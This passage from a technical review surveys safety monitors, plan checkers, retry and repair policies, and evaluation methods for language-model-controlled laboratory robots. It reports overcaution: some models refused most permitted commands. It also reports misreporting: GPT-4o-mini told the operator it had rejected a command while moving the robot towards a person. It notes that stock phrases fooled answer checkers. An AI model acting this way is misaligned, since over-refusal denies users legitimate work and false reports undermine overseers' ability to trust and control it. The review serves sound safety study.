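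### Why a stop after 13 seconds suits pipetting but not a moving arm

AEGIS took an average of 13.27 seconds to stop the robot after a failed dispense. Waiting for the camera frames took about 4 seconds and the model's assessment 5.5. The rest was spent waiting for the robot to reach a point in its program where it could pause, which in these tests was when it dropped the used tip.

This delay is usually acceptable for pipetting. A well that received too little liquid does not get worse in 13 seconds, and pausing then still saves the remaining wells and perhaps hours of work on a plate that would give misleading data. The main exception is a plan that uses the same tip for several wells, because the robot may contaminate the next well before AEGIS finishes its assessment.

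The same delay would make the monitor useless for preventing collisions with a moving arm. An arm moving at 25 cm per second would travel more than three metres in 13 seconds. A faster vision-language model would not be enough, because the robot would still pause only at the next suitable point in its program, which might come after the collision. An arm needs a mechanism that can interrupt a movement, such as a force limit in its controller or a safety-rated sensor that stops the motors directly.

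### A humanoid robot from text to hardware

Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, apply a similar sequence of stages to a language model that controls a humanoid robot. The model receives spoken commands as text, reads sensors through software tools and calls other tools to move the robot. Its instructions include five rules:

- Stop if the camera disconnects.
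- Move at no more than 30% of full speed if a person is within 1 metre.
- Stop if a person is within 0.5 metres.
- Sit down if the battery falls below 15%.
- Stay inside the marked workspace.

In the first stage, the model gets text commands and invented sensor readings. In the second, it controls a physics simulation of the robot, and in the third, it controls the real robot, a Unitree G1. During each session of 100 commands, a simulated person approaches, the camera disconnects, the battery runs down, and the operator sometimes tells the robot to ignore a limit.

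The table shows the total number of rule violations in five sessions. The researchers ran each test twice, once with the whole conversation in the model's input and once with only the 20 most recent messages and a summary of the rest.

| Model | Text, full history | Text, short history | Simulation, full history | Simulation, short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
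| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | 156 | 51 | 180 | 65 |

These are small or older models, so the counts are weak evidence about the best models now available. The comparison between stages is more useful. The two models with the most violations in text also had the most in simulation, so a text test could have ruled them out before simulation. However, a shorter history nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations in text but slightly reduced them in simulation, so a laboratory should not assume that changing a model's set-up will have the same effect in both stages.

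Bajrami and colleagues disconnected the real robot's camera once, and the robot refused to move, as the rule requires. This single test is weak evidence that the model controlling the robot follows the rule. The model, a larger version of Qwen3, had no violations in simulation but refused 62% of commands outright, so it might well have stayed still with the camera connected. The systematic hardware tests are still under way.

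The other models were also often too cautious. When a person stood between 0.5 and 1 metre away and the operator asked for a higher speed, the correct response was to move at 30%, but Claude often refused to move at all. Only Gemini reduced the speed at least once in every text session, and it still refused most of these commands.

In one logged case, GPT-4o-mini sent the operator a message that it had rejected a command, but at the same time it moved the robot at 50% speed towards a person 0.6 metres away. A monitor should therefore check the commands sent to the robot, not the model's description of them. When the camera disconnected with a person nearby, Gemini called the stop command hundreds of times and never finished its reply, a failure that could make the robot unresponsive. The researchers then limited each reply to 20 tool calls.

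Speed is the more basic obstacle. With the full history, the three commercial models typically took between 4.4 and 5.9 seconds to respond to a command. The small Qwen model, running on a local computer, took 1.3 seconds. The test allows half a second to stop after the camera signal is lost, and certified protective stops react within milliseconds. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that ordinary fixed software should enforce the distance, camera and battery rules. That leaves the language model with judgements that are harder to write as rules, such as not handing over a tool blade-first, which the benchmark does not yet test.

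Fixed software also depends on its sensors. The simulated distance readings could be wrong by 0.1 metres. In 3 of the 61 violations by commercial models in the text stage, the reading was within the rule but the true distance was not. A laboratory should allow for this error when it sets its stopping distance.

### Monitoring people and chemicals

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors a whole room at the University of Liverpool where three mobile robots work. It uses ordinary cameras to detect people who are lying on the floor or not wearing lab coats, and heat-sensing cameras to monitor places such as hotplates. If a person may have collapsed, the system alerts colleagues and uses a vision-language model to choose robot positions that keep the way clear. It does the same for a possible fire, partly because the robots' lithium batteries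 are flammable.

In tests on recorded data from the laboratory, the system detected hazards with 97% accuracy and made the right decision 95% of the time. It did not control real robots in these tests. The fire alarm goes off above a set temperature, which was 55 °C in the tests, so a plan that heats a flask to 60 °C in view of the camera could trigger it. The person who approves the plan would need to set a suitable threshold for each experiment, and the system should supplement the room's smoke detectors rather than replace them.

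*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) converts written safety rules into monitors that can pass, change or block each of a robot's actions. One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach. When the robot is about to pour one of them, the monitor checks the contents of the receiving container and blocks the action if they include the other.

LabGuard's monitors caught 41 of 70 unsafe scenarios when built from a language model's translations and 54 when built from correct, human-checked ones. Both sets missed the other 16 because LabGuard had no monitor for the hazard, such as a reaction that produces its own heat. Better translation could therefore recover 13 of the 29 cases that the first set missed, but the rest need new kinds of monitor. The monitors built from correct translations also raised four false alarms on 30 safe scenarios.

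All of these tests took place in simulation, where the software has an exact record of what each container holds. In a real laboratory, that information comes from labels and earlier commands, so a correct rule could still fail if a beaker of bleach is unlabelled.

### Vision-language models as inspectors

Many laboratory monitors use a vision-language model to detect errors. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* presents a module that helps mobile robots inspect their own work, for example by detecting a vial that is out of place. According to Setty and colleagues, the module inspects the result after each action, so it can stop an error from spreading but cannot prevent the first one. *RoboChemist* (2025) uses a vision-language model both to plan a chemistry experiment and to verify each outcome. Using one model for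 both is convenient, but if it misinterprets what a step should achieve, it may also accept the wrong result.

General models may not be good enough for this job without extra training. *LabRobFail* (2026) tested four open models on failures by laboratory robots. They detected failures with 47% to 60% accuracy and identified when the failure happened in only 6% to 14% of cases. These models are fairly small, and newer ones may do much better. A laboratory can check a model by staging a few failures with its own equipment and liquids, as the AEGIS team did with water.

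A monitor must also be able to overrule the planner. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks conditions before and after every action. Once it halts the robot, it rejects all further actions, so the planner cannot override the halt by proposing a different step. But the monitor would also reject a useful step, such as switching off a heater, so the laboratory would need another way to make the equipment safe.

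Automata takes the opposite approach and tries to keep the run going. In the company's demonstration, a robot arm finds no tube rack in the expected place. The control software calls Claude, which uses cameras to locate the rack in the centrifuge and proposes moving it to the scanner. The software then assesses the proposal, changes the plan and continues without an operator. Automata says misplaced labware causes about 80% of its robot-arm errors, so this could prevent many interruptions. But the announcement describes one example and gives no success rate, and nobody outside the company appears to have tested the claim. A laboratory considering such a system for overnight runs should ask how often it proposes a wrong fix, and whether the software checks each fix against the same safety rules as the original plan.

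## Deciding what to do with a plan that fails

A laboratory needs a policy for plans that fail a check. Automata's software changes the plan and continues, while RABIT stops the experiment. The table lists the main choices, which a laboratory can combine.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return the error to the planner | The checker can name the step and the missing fact | The repair fixes only what the checker reported, or changes the experiment |
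| Draw several candidates and choose one | Planning is cheap and a good option is probably among them | The checker ranks them badly |
| Hand the task to a classical planner | A formal description of the actions exists | The search is slow and ignores hazards outside the description |
| Ask a person | The instruction is ambiguous or needs judgement | Frequent questions get careless answers |
| Reject all or part of the task | No safe plan turns up within the retry limit | The laboratory loses harmless work |
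| Stop a run under way | The equipment no longer behaves as the plan assumed | The equipment stops in a dangerous position |

### How many accepted plans are unsafe

The choice depends partly on how far a laboratory can trust a plan that passes. Let p be the share of the planner's plans that are unsafe, m the checker's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. Of all the plans, a share p·m is unsafe but accepted, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is safe and accepted. The unsafe share of the accepted plans is therefore:

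p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

This example uses invented values. If 30% of plans are unsafe (p = 0.30), and the checker accepts 20% of unsafe plans (m = 0.20) and rejects 10% of safe ones (f = 0.10), then out of 100 plans it accepts 6 of the 30 unsafe plans and 63 of the 70 safe ones. So 6 of the 69 accepted plans are unsafe, or about 8.7%.

A poor checker barely lowers the share of plans that are invalid. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote plans for rearranging blocks and then judged them. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones, so 41% of the accepted plans were invalid, compared with 45% without any check. GPT-4 is an old model, and "invalid" here means that a plan broke the puzzle's rules or missed the goal, not that it was dangerous.

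### Drawing a new plan

The simplest response is to discard the rejected plan and have the planner write another from scratch. This gets more tasks an accepted plan, but if each new plan is independent of the last and equally likely to be unsafe, the share of accepted plans that are unsafe stays at 8.7% however often the planner tries. If r is the share of plans rejected, the chance that the first accepted plan is unsafe is p·m + r·p·m + r²·p·m + … = p·m / (1 − r). This is the same formula as before, since 1 − r is the share of plans accepted.

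In practice, some tasks are harder than others, which increases the share of unsafe plans accepted after redrawing. Suppose the planner writes unsafe plans 10% of the time for half the tasks and 50% of the time for the other half. The average is still 30%, and 8.7% of the plans accepted at the first attempt are unsafe. But most of the tasks that need a second attempt are hard ones, so 12.5% of the plans accepted at that attempt are unsafe. If the planner keeps trying until every task has an accepted plan, 10.3% of all accepted plans are unsafe.

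*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect in programming. Models wrote up to 200 solutions per task, a basic set of tests accepted or rejected them, and a fuller set showed which accepted solutions were wrong. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, and with a large enough penalty it was best to make no attempts.

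The same calculation gives a retry limit for the invented laboratory. At the first attempt, the checker accepts 10.5 safe plans for every unsafe one, so running the accepted plans is worthwhile only if the harm from an unsafe plan is less than 10.5 times the benefit of a safe one. At the second attempt, the ratio drops to about 7. A laboratory that estimates the harm at eight times the benefit should therefore allow only one attempt. If an unsafe plan could release toxic gas, the harm is far greater, and the laboratory needs a better checker before it runs any of these plans.

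Many failed attempts are also a warning about the plan that finally passes. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026), a study of mathematical answers, applies a version of the formula to answers that pass only after many failures, dividing p·m by the observed pass rate. For example, if a checker misses only 2% of wrong answers and the model needs 20 attempts to get one pass, the pass rate is about 5%, and the accepted answer has roughly a 39% chance of being wrong. An approver should therefore see how many earlier versions failed, as well as the version that passed.

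### Repairing the rejected plan

Many systems, including PRISM, return the checker's message to the planner and ask for a repair. In the block experiment, feedback from a symbolic validator raised the number of valid plans from 40 to 88 out of 100. But the validator also defined what counted as valid, so the result doesn't show whether the plans had faults outside its rules.

Repairing rejected plans can raise the share of accepted plans that are unsafe if the repairs remove only the faults the checker detects. In the invented example, the checker rejects 31 of the 100 plans, including 24 unsafe ones, and accepts 69, of which 6 (8.7%) are unsafe. Suppose the planner repairs all 31 until they pass, but 6 of the unsafe ones also had a fault that the checker cannot detect. The laboratory now has 100 accepted plans, of which 12 are unsafe. If the repairs had removed every fault, only 6 would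 be. The share rises above 8.7% once three or more of the repaired plans are still unsafe. The repairs to the eight-step plan also left an undetected fault, because none of them added a counterweight to the centrifuge.

Direct measurements of this effect in physical plans are hard to find, and the closest experiment concerns software. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) asked ten models to repair 265 programs that could leave data half-updated or repeat work after a crash, with up to two rounds each. The feedback always stated the requirement and that the program had failed it, and sometimes added the result of a simple code check or the crash that had exposed the fault. A repair counted as successful only if the program survived every crash scenario under two database settings. Strong models repaired nearly all the programs.

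This is encouraging, but every message stated the whole requirement, so the models were given more information than which test had failed. A laboratory's checker should also state the whole requirement. The message "Step 4 failed: door open" may lead to a narrower repair than "the door must stay closed whenever the device is dosing, to keep powder out of the room".

Mahmud and colleagues also found that a single test can make a program look more reliable than it is. Of the database programs that never left an update half-finished in the default setting, 54% did so when the database library no longer protected them. For a physical plan, the equivalent precaution is to test the repaired version under conditions on which the planner has not received feedback, such as slightly different object positions.

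Small repairs are easier to review than a rewritten plan. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a planner that first tries edits that follow directly from the action descriptions. If a grasp fails because the robot is too far away, the planner adds a step to move the robot closer, and if an object is in a closed container, it adds a step to open the container. The language model gets only the errors that these edits cannot fix. The planner limits how many times the model can try and stops the automatic edits when they lead back to an earlier plan.

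*SafeBranch* (2026) uses the type of hazard to decide where a repair should begin. If the plan is missing a final action, such as switching off a burner, the model adds it at the end. If an object is in the wrong place, the model starts again from the step that put it there and leaves the earlier steps unchanged.

Even a small repair can spoil the experiment. In VERID's test, changing eight pipette tips to seven altered the dose in some wells. If adding solvent breaks a rule, deleting that step removes the violation, and the plan passes unless its goal mentions the solvent. A scientist could mark the amounts, times and control samples that the planner must not change. For everything else, the software can show the scientist how the repaired plan differs from the original.

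### Choosing among candidates

A planner can also propose several actions at each step for a checker to choose from. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes. The planner proposed 16 candidates, a second language model judged each one five times, and the robot carried out the candidate with the highest average score. The success rate rose from 65% to 71% on one benchmark and from 44% to 49% on another.

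The gain came from training the second model on examples of mistakes. Without that training, the same model scored 64% and 44%, no better than the planner alone. When another language model graded the candidates, it rated at least one correct 68% of the time with two candidates and 89% with ten. Choosing among 16 candidates took 8 seconds per step instead of 3, which is acceptable while writing a plan but slow for controlling a moving arm.

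These figures measure success, not safety, and the method carries out the best candidate even if all are bad. A laboratory should discard candidates that break a fixed rule, then rank the rest and reject those too if none scores well enough.

The second model also reads the planner's reasoning. It did just as well on the first benchmark when Singhi and colleagues removed the camera image, possibly because the reasoning already described the scene. Relying on the reasoning makes the check less independent, because a planner that misdescribes the scene may mislead its checker too. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, avoid this by withholding the planner's explanation from the judge. Evidence in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers for mathematical answers, suggests that this precaution is justified.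 Single symbols or stock opening phrases were enough to raise the rate of false acceptances to between 6% and 81%, depending on the model.

A classical planner searches the formal description of the actions for a sequence that reaches the goal, without using a language model. This helps when a language model keeps putting steps in the wrong order, although the search can be slow, as it was in Wu and colleagues' tests. The resulting plan obeys every rule in the description, so checking it against those rules again adds little, but a person still has to look for hazards that the description leaves out.

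### Asking a person

If an instruction is ambiguous, neither repair nor search can establish what the user meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model lists four possible next actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1, and KnowNo keeps those that reach a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

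The software sets the threshold from calibration cases in which someone has recorded the right action. It scores each case as 1 minus the model's confidence in that action, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With N cases and a tolerated failure rate ε, it takes the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The threshold is 1 minus that score.

Suppose there are nine cases and the tolerated failure rate is 20%. The model's confidence in the right action was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.10. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the eighth score is 0.65, so the confidence threshold is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The robot then gets an instruction about a microwave, with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The table groups the remaining options together.

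| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Anything else | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Asks which bowl, since two options reach 0.35 |
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Puts the plastic bowl in |

If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it falls in the first eight at least 80% of the time. When it does, the right action is among the options KnowNo keeps. This holds even if the model's confidence is unreliable, because KnowNo then sets a lower threshold and asks more questions.

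Ren and colleagues' kitchen robot, set to choose correctly in at least 85% of trials, did so in 87% and asked for help in 67%. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the action it chose. The 85% guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its choice and that people answer its questions correctly. In a sorting task with several steps, the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials, often enough that a busy researcher might start answering without looking.

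A failure rate of 15% is far too high for hazardous work, but lower rates require more calibration cases. KnowNo needs at least 1/ε − 1 cases for a failure rate of ε, so a rate of one in a thousand requires 999. With fewer, it keeps every option and always asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by training the language model to produce smaller sets of options.

The most fragile assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that such guarantees no longer hold for moving robots when the surroundings change, and proposes adjusting them to a measured quantity such as traffic density. According to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), changing a language model's runtime settings can invalidate the calibration even when the tasks stay the same. A laboratory would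 therefore have to recalibrate after updating the model, changing its settings or adding equipment.

### Rejecting all or part of a task

Some requests mix harmless and dangerous parts. In an example from Taheri and colleagues, a user asks a robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and to leave the oven on with its door open. One existing checker accepts the dangerous part, and another refuses the whole request. Taheri and colleagues' system, RuleGraph, drops the dangerous part and plans the rest. If repeated repairs to the plan fail, RuleGraph revises the goal, and it refuses if the new goal is unsafe, impossible or unchanged. On 97 long requests of this kind, which the team wrote itself, RuleGraph carried out none of the harmful parts and completed the legitimate ones in 83.5% of cases.

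Partial completion suits household chores better than experiments, because RuleGraph might drop an experiment's control sample. RuleGraph also discards any safety rule that would make a legitimate part of the request impossible, but in a laboratory the safety officer should make that decision.

A checker can also reject too much. *Checking the Checkers* cites one that accepts 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of right ones. If a plan checker had these rates and 30% of plans were unsafe, only 1.4% of the accepted plans would be unsafe, but the checker would also reject about 27 of the 70 safe plans in every 100. A laboratory might accept that for work with toxic gases, but researchers doing routine dilutions would probably look for a way around the checker.

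Drawing a new plan after each rejection makes up for some false alarms if they are random. But if a badly written rule rejects every safe plan for a task, redrawing makes matters worse, because any plan that eventually passes must be unsafe. After several failures on the same rule, someone should examine the rule as well as the plans.

### Stopping a run safely

Rejecting a plan before it runs leaves the equipment as it was, but stopping a run partway can create a new hazard. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) treats "stop" as inherently safe and concentrates on checking forward movements, which is reasonable for a small robot that drives around a room looking for a can. RABIT also stops immediately, as the Hein Lab recommended. Wattoo and colleagues instead suggest a fail-safe procedure for cases where stopping would leave a robot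 arm holding a volatile substance, because someone could bump into the arm.

The right response to a failure depends on the step at which it occurs. If the repaired eight-step plan fails during dosing, the device can stop the powder and keep its door closed. Once the vial contains solvent, the arm should return it to the grid and fit a stopper before parking. A centrifuge should slow down with its lid locked. For a heated reaction, switching off the heat is usually right, but switching off the stirrer too may let heat build up in part of the mixture, so a chemist has to decide in advance what to switch off.

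An arm that is about to hit a person must stop immediately, whatever it is holding. The safe procedure can follow once the person has moved away, provided the arm still works and the software has correctly identified what is in the gripper. Otherwise, the system should keep people back and call someone trained to deal with the substance.

Samani and Atkeson note that a monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to prevent the violation. If a flask is warming by 0.5 °C per second and cooling takes 10 seconds to have an effect, the monitor must act at least 5 °C below the limit. The fallback also has preconditions. For example, the arm cannot return a vial to the grid if another vial has taken its slot. A checker can test before the run whether a safe fallback is available from every step, and reject the plan if any step lacks one.

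## Testing the checks themselves

The miss and false-alarm rates in the previous section were invented. A laboratory can measure its own checker's rates by taking a set of working plans, putting an error into some of them, and having the checker judge them all. The share of faulty plans it accepts is the miss rate, and the share of good plans it rejects is the false-alarm rate. The test needs good plans because a checker that rejects everything would get a perfect score on faulty plans alone.

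The faults should also be new to the people who built the checker. Builders tend to think of faults their rules already cover, and RABIT's trial shows how much this can inflate a score.

### RABIT's trial

Wattoo and colleagues first tested RABIT with unsafe commands written to trigger each of its rules, such as a command to move the arm into the vial grid. RABIT detected all of them, which shows that the team had programmed these cases correctly.

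RABIT detected every fault written from its own rules. The researchers then asked a collaborator to put bugs into working scripts, as an inexperienced programmer might. The collaborator could change, delete or reorder commands but could not touch the equipment. RABIT detected 8 of the 16 changes that had potentially unsafe consequences.

After the team modified RABIT, it detected 12 of the 16, and with the simulator it detected 13, or 81%. It never raised a false alarm. The table gives detection by severity. Its last column adds up to 12, so it appears to describe the modified tool without the simulator.

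| Severity | Example | Faults | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Spilling solid | 3 | 1 |
| Medium-low | Dropping a test tube | 1 | 1 |
| Medium-high | Hitting a wall, the platform or the vial grid | 6 | 4 |
| High | Breaking the dosing device | 6 | 6 |

RABIT did best on the most expensive accidents, which is encouraging. But the scale has no category for injuring a person.

The problems RABIT missed needed three kinds of fix. Some were missed because RABIT's description of the arms lacked details, such as the length of a held vial or the exact position of a second arm, and the team could fix these in software.

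RABIT also raised no alarm when the collaborator deleted the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment continued without the vial. Wattoo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a gripper sensor. That would explain missing a gripper that closes on nothing, but a deleted command should have been easier to catch. RABIT's published rules require robotArmHolding to be 1 before the arm places an object, and without a pick-up it should still have been 0. The paper does not explain why this rule raised no alarm. Reading the rules would not have revealed the problem, which is a good reason to run such tests.

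The remaining kind of error was an arm silently skipping a position it could not reach. RABIT did not detect this until the team added a second check by replaying the script in the simulator.

The 81% is a poor estimate of how well RABIT would detect new faults, because the team had modified the tool after seeing these ones. The only result on unseen faults is the original 8 of 16, and measuring the improvement would require injecting a fresh set. The devices' own protections and the checks in the scripts also stayed on during the trial. The team didn't deliberately introduce errors into RABIT's settings, although a wrong minus sign had got into them during the pilot. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating the detection rate as the likelihood of catching unsafe behaviour in practice. They also don't say how many safe runs they checked, so their report of no false alarms doesn't show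 how low the false-alarm rate is.

### What a small test can show

Sixteen faults are few, and another 16 might have given a different score. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true detection rate. If a checker finds a share p of n faults, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval is roughly 57% to 93% for 13 of 16, and 28% to 72% for the original 8 of 16. These intervals account only for chance in which faults were in the test. They do not correct for modifying the tool afterwards, or for using a collaborator whose mistakes differ from a language model's.

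A perfect score also leaves room for doubt. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all of n independent faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Language models given AEGIS's rules found all 13 faults injected into laboratory programs. With n = 13, m is 0.206, so their true miss rate could be as high as about 21%. RABIT caught all 6 of the most severe faults, so its true miss rate could be as high as 39%. An approver should use this upper limit, rather than the observed miss rate of zero, in the formula for the share of accepted plans that are unsafe.

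The number n must count only cases that differ in ways that matter to the checker. A program that applies fixed rules gives the same verdict every time, so running one faulty plan 100 times counts as one case. A hundred plans that all omit the step of opening the same door add little more. Each of AEGIS's 13 injected faults broke one rule, so at least nine of its 22 rules had no fault to test them.

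Physical tests are slower, so they often include even fewer trials. AEGIS's camera monitor detected 3 of 5 partial dispenses of red dye, and Setty and colleagues give an interval of 23% to 88% for that detection rate. It detected 0 of 5 for water, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 43%.

A monitor that learns from examples also needs its training data kept strictly separate from its test data. Setty and colleagues held out one plate at a time and trained the camera monitor on normal wells from the other plates. They set its alarm threshold using the held-out plate's first normal well, then scored the rest of that plate. This imitates a laboratory loading a new plate. The separation was slightly incomplete because they had chosen the number of image patterns using all 26 normal wells. This probably made little difference, since the monitor found 64% of the planted failures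 in this test and 60% of the partial dispenses of coloured dye in the live runs, but there were few live runs.

The tester should also confirm that each injected fault happened. Setty and colleagues found it hard to stage a visible air bubble, and some of their six may have been too small for the camera to resolve. The monitor's score of 1 in 6 on bubbles could therefore be partly due to the test. For liquid faults, weighing the plate before and after would often show whether the fault occurred.

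### Errors in the reference answers

Counts of misses and false alarms are accurate only if the plans are labelled correctly. The 11 programs assumed to be correct in AEGIS's test came from Opentrons's official tutorials and protocol library, but two of the tutorials reused a pipette tip in a way that contaminates a dilution series. The models flagged both. If these two had still been labelled correct, the best models would have had three false alarms instead of one, and an F1 of about 0.90 instead of 0.97.

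Correcting the labels was right, but this kind of correction can inflate a checker's score. If people re-examine only the "good" plans that the checker rejected, every label they correct will raise that score. A "good" plan with a fault that the checker missed keeps its label and counts as a correct pass. A laboratory should therefore also re-examine some of the plans the checker accepted.

Hsu and colleagues used GPT-5's biologist-approved plan as the reference for the PCR test, so GPT-5's perfect score in that setting came from comparing its plan with itself. DESPITE's validator avoids this problem by scoring a plan by the conditions it has to meet.

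Large test sets need a language model to write most of the cases, and many of those cases are bad. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated 33,728 tasks for the DESPITE benchmark. A program then checked whether planning software could find both a safe plan and an unsafe one for each task, and returned failures to the model for up to five rounds of repair. After these repairs, 46.0% of the tasks still failed. People reviewed the remaining 18,219 and rejected 32.6% because the logic was questionable, the setting was implausible or the description of the danger was incomplete. About 36% of the generated tasks reached the benchmark.

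Zhang and colleagues put the model's fees at about one cent per accepted task, so the main expense was human time. The automatic check could confirm that a task was solvable but not that its danger made sense, and a third of the tasks it passed were not good enough. A laboratory that skipped human review would therefore be testing its checker against many wrong answers. At least one person reviewed each task, but where only one did, it is unknown how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. Having two people independently label a sample would show this with little extra work.

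### Language models as judges

Labeling by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model judge the results instead. Several teams have compared such judges with people. *EMBGuard* (2026) covers descriptions of household hazards, and *LPS-Bench* (2026) covers the safety of agents that operate a computer. *ShellBench* (2026) tests whether software agents met individual criteria, some of them about safety, and *DailySafe* (2026) covers everyday conversations that include images. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) had a model judge whether each action on a website had its intended effect. Samani and Atkeson review the only one of these comparisons that used a deterministic validator, the experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks.

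Simple agreement can mislead. If 90 of 100 plans are safe, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side approves. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and the judge that approves everything has a κ of 0. The value for GPT-4 in the table is calculated from its published counts.

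| Source | Judge | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EMBGuard* | GPT-4o | Majority of three students | κ = 0.90 |
| *LPS-Bench* | DeepSeek-R1 | Cases on which two people agreed | 202 of 210 |
| *ShellBench* | GPT-6.1 Sol | Consensus of people | 250 of 278, κ = 0.75 |
| *DailySafe*, safety verdicts | Claude Opus 5.5 | Manual audit | 269 of 300 |
| *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* | Language model | The researchers | 41 of 50 |
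| Block plans, in Samani and Atkeson | GPT-4 | Symbolic validator | 61 of 100, κ = 0.15 |

The newer judges agree with people far better than GPT-4 agreed with the validator, but the tasks differ too much to tell how much of the difference comes from better judges. Checking a plan for moving blocks requires tracking the state through every step, which is harder than recognising a hazard in a description. No study in the table compared a judge with a validator on whether plans were safe. The closest evidence is from CAPSafe, in which Farag and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B judged 92.6% of single household actions correctly.

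Overall agreement also doesn't show which way the judge errs. On *ShellBench*'s safety criteria, people agreed with the judge 90% of the time, but they confirmed 81 of its 84 passes and only 10 of its 17 fails. The judge had therefore passed 3 of the 13 criteria that people failed (23%) and failed 7 of the 88 that people passed (8%). Thirteen cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the team picked the sample partly by the judge's verdict, so the rates in ordinary use could differ. Still, missing anything like 23% of safety failures would be a serious problem in a laboratory.

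The choice of cases can also make judges look better. *LPS-Bench* left out the six runs on which its two annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. If the judge had been wrong on all six, its agreement would fall from 96% to 94%.

Some errors are systematic, so asking the judge several times will not remove them. In one example from *EMBGuard*, the reference answer was a paper wrapper caught between the plates of a hair straightener, and a model described the straightener as lying on paper. People recognised the same fire risk in both, but the judge marked the model's answer wrong because the paper was in a different position. The judge also treated a sponge in a microwave door and a tea towel across it as different hazards, although both obstruct the door. Despite the κ of 0.90, *EMBGuard* concludes that a language-model judge is not the best method for safety-critical settings.

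A laboratory should check plans with a program wherever it can write down a rule, and use language-model judges for the rest. Before relying on a judge, the laboratory should have people label some of its own plans without seeing the judge's verdicts, as *ShellBench*'s annotators did.

### Measuring a simulator's error

A simulator also needs to be tested, by comparing its results with real runs. Most published comparisons come from robotics, where researchers use simulators to compare policies (trained controllers that turn camera images into movements). *PolaRiS* (2025) ran each policy 20 times in each real environment and 50 times per task in simulation, then compared the success rates.

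Suppose three policies get these invented results:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 65% |
| C | 90% | 95% |

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses the first three measures below, and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a simulator for surgical robots, adds the fourth.

| Measure | What it tests | Value here |
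|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Whether simulated scores follow real ones in a straight line | 0.92 |
| Spearman correlation | Whether the order is the same | 0.50 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | How far apart wrongly ordered policies really are | 6.7 points |
| Mean bias error | Whether simulated scores are too high or too low on average | +10 points |

To calculate the rank violation, the software finds the largest difference in real success between each policy and any policy that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it. These differences are 10 points for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, which average 6.7. The bias is the average of simulated minus real success. The three policies differ by 20, 5 and 5 points, so the bias is 10 points.

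Despite its Pearson correlation of 0.92, this simulator ranks A above B and overstates A's success by 20 points. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.91, on three tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 across eight policies, with GPT-4o scoring the simulated runs. It also reports that more varied tasks and surroundings improved the correlation. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the correlation was strong on all four tasks, but scores were slightly higher in simulation than in reality. That difference hardly matters when choosing the better of two policies, but it matters a good deal when deciding whether something is safe to run.

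Even these comparisons take a lot of work, because someone has to recreate the same scene in both settings. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes this as very difficult to do accurately and compares only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both.

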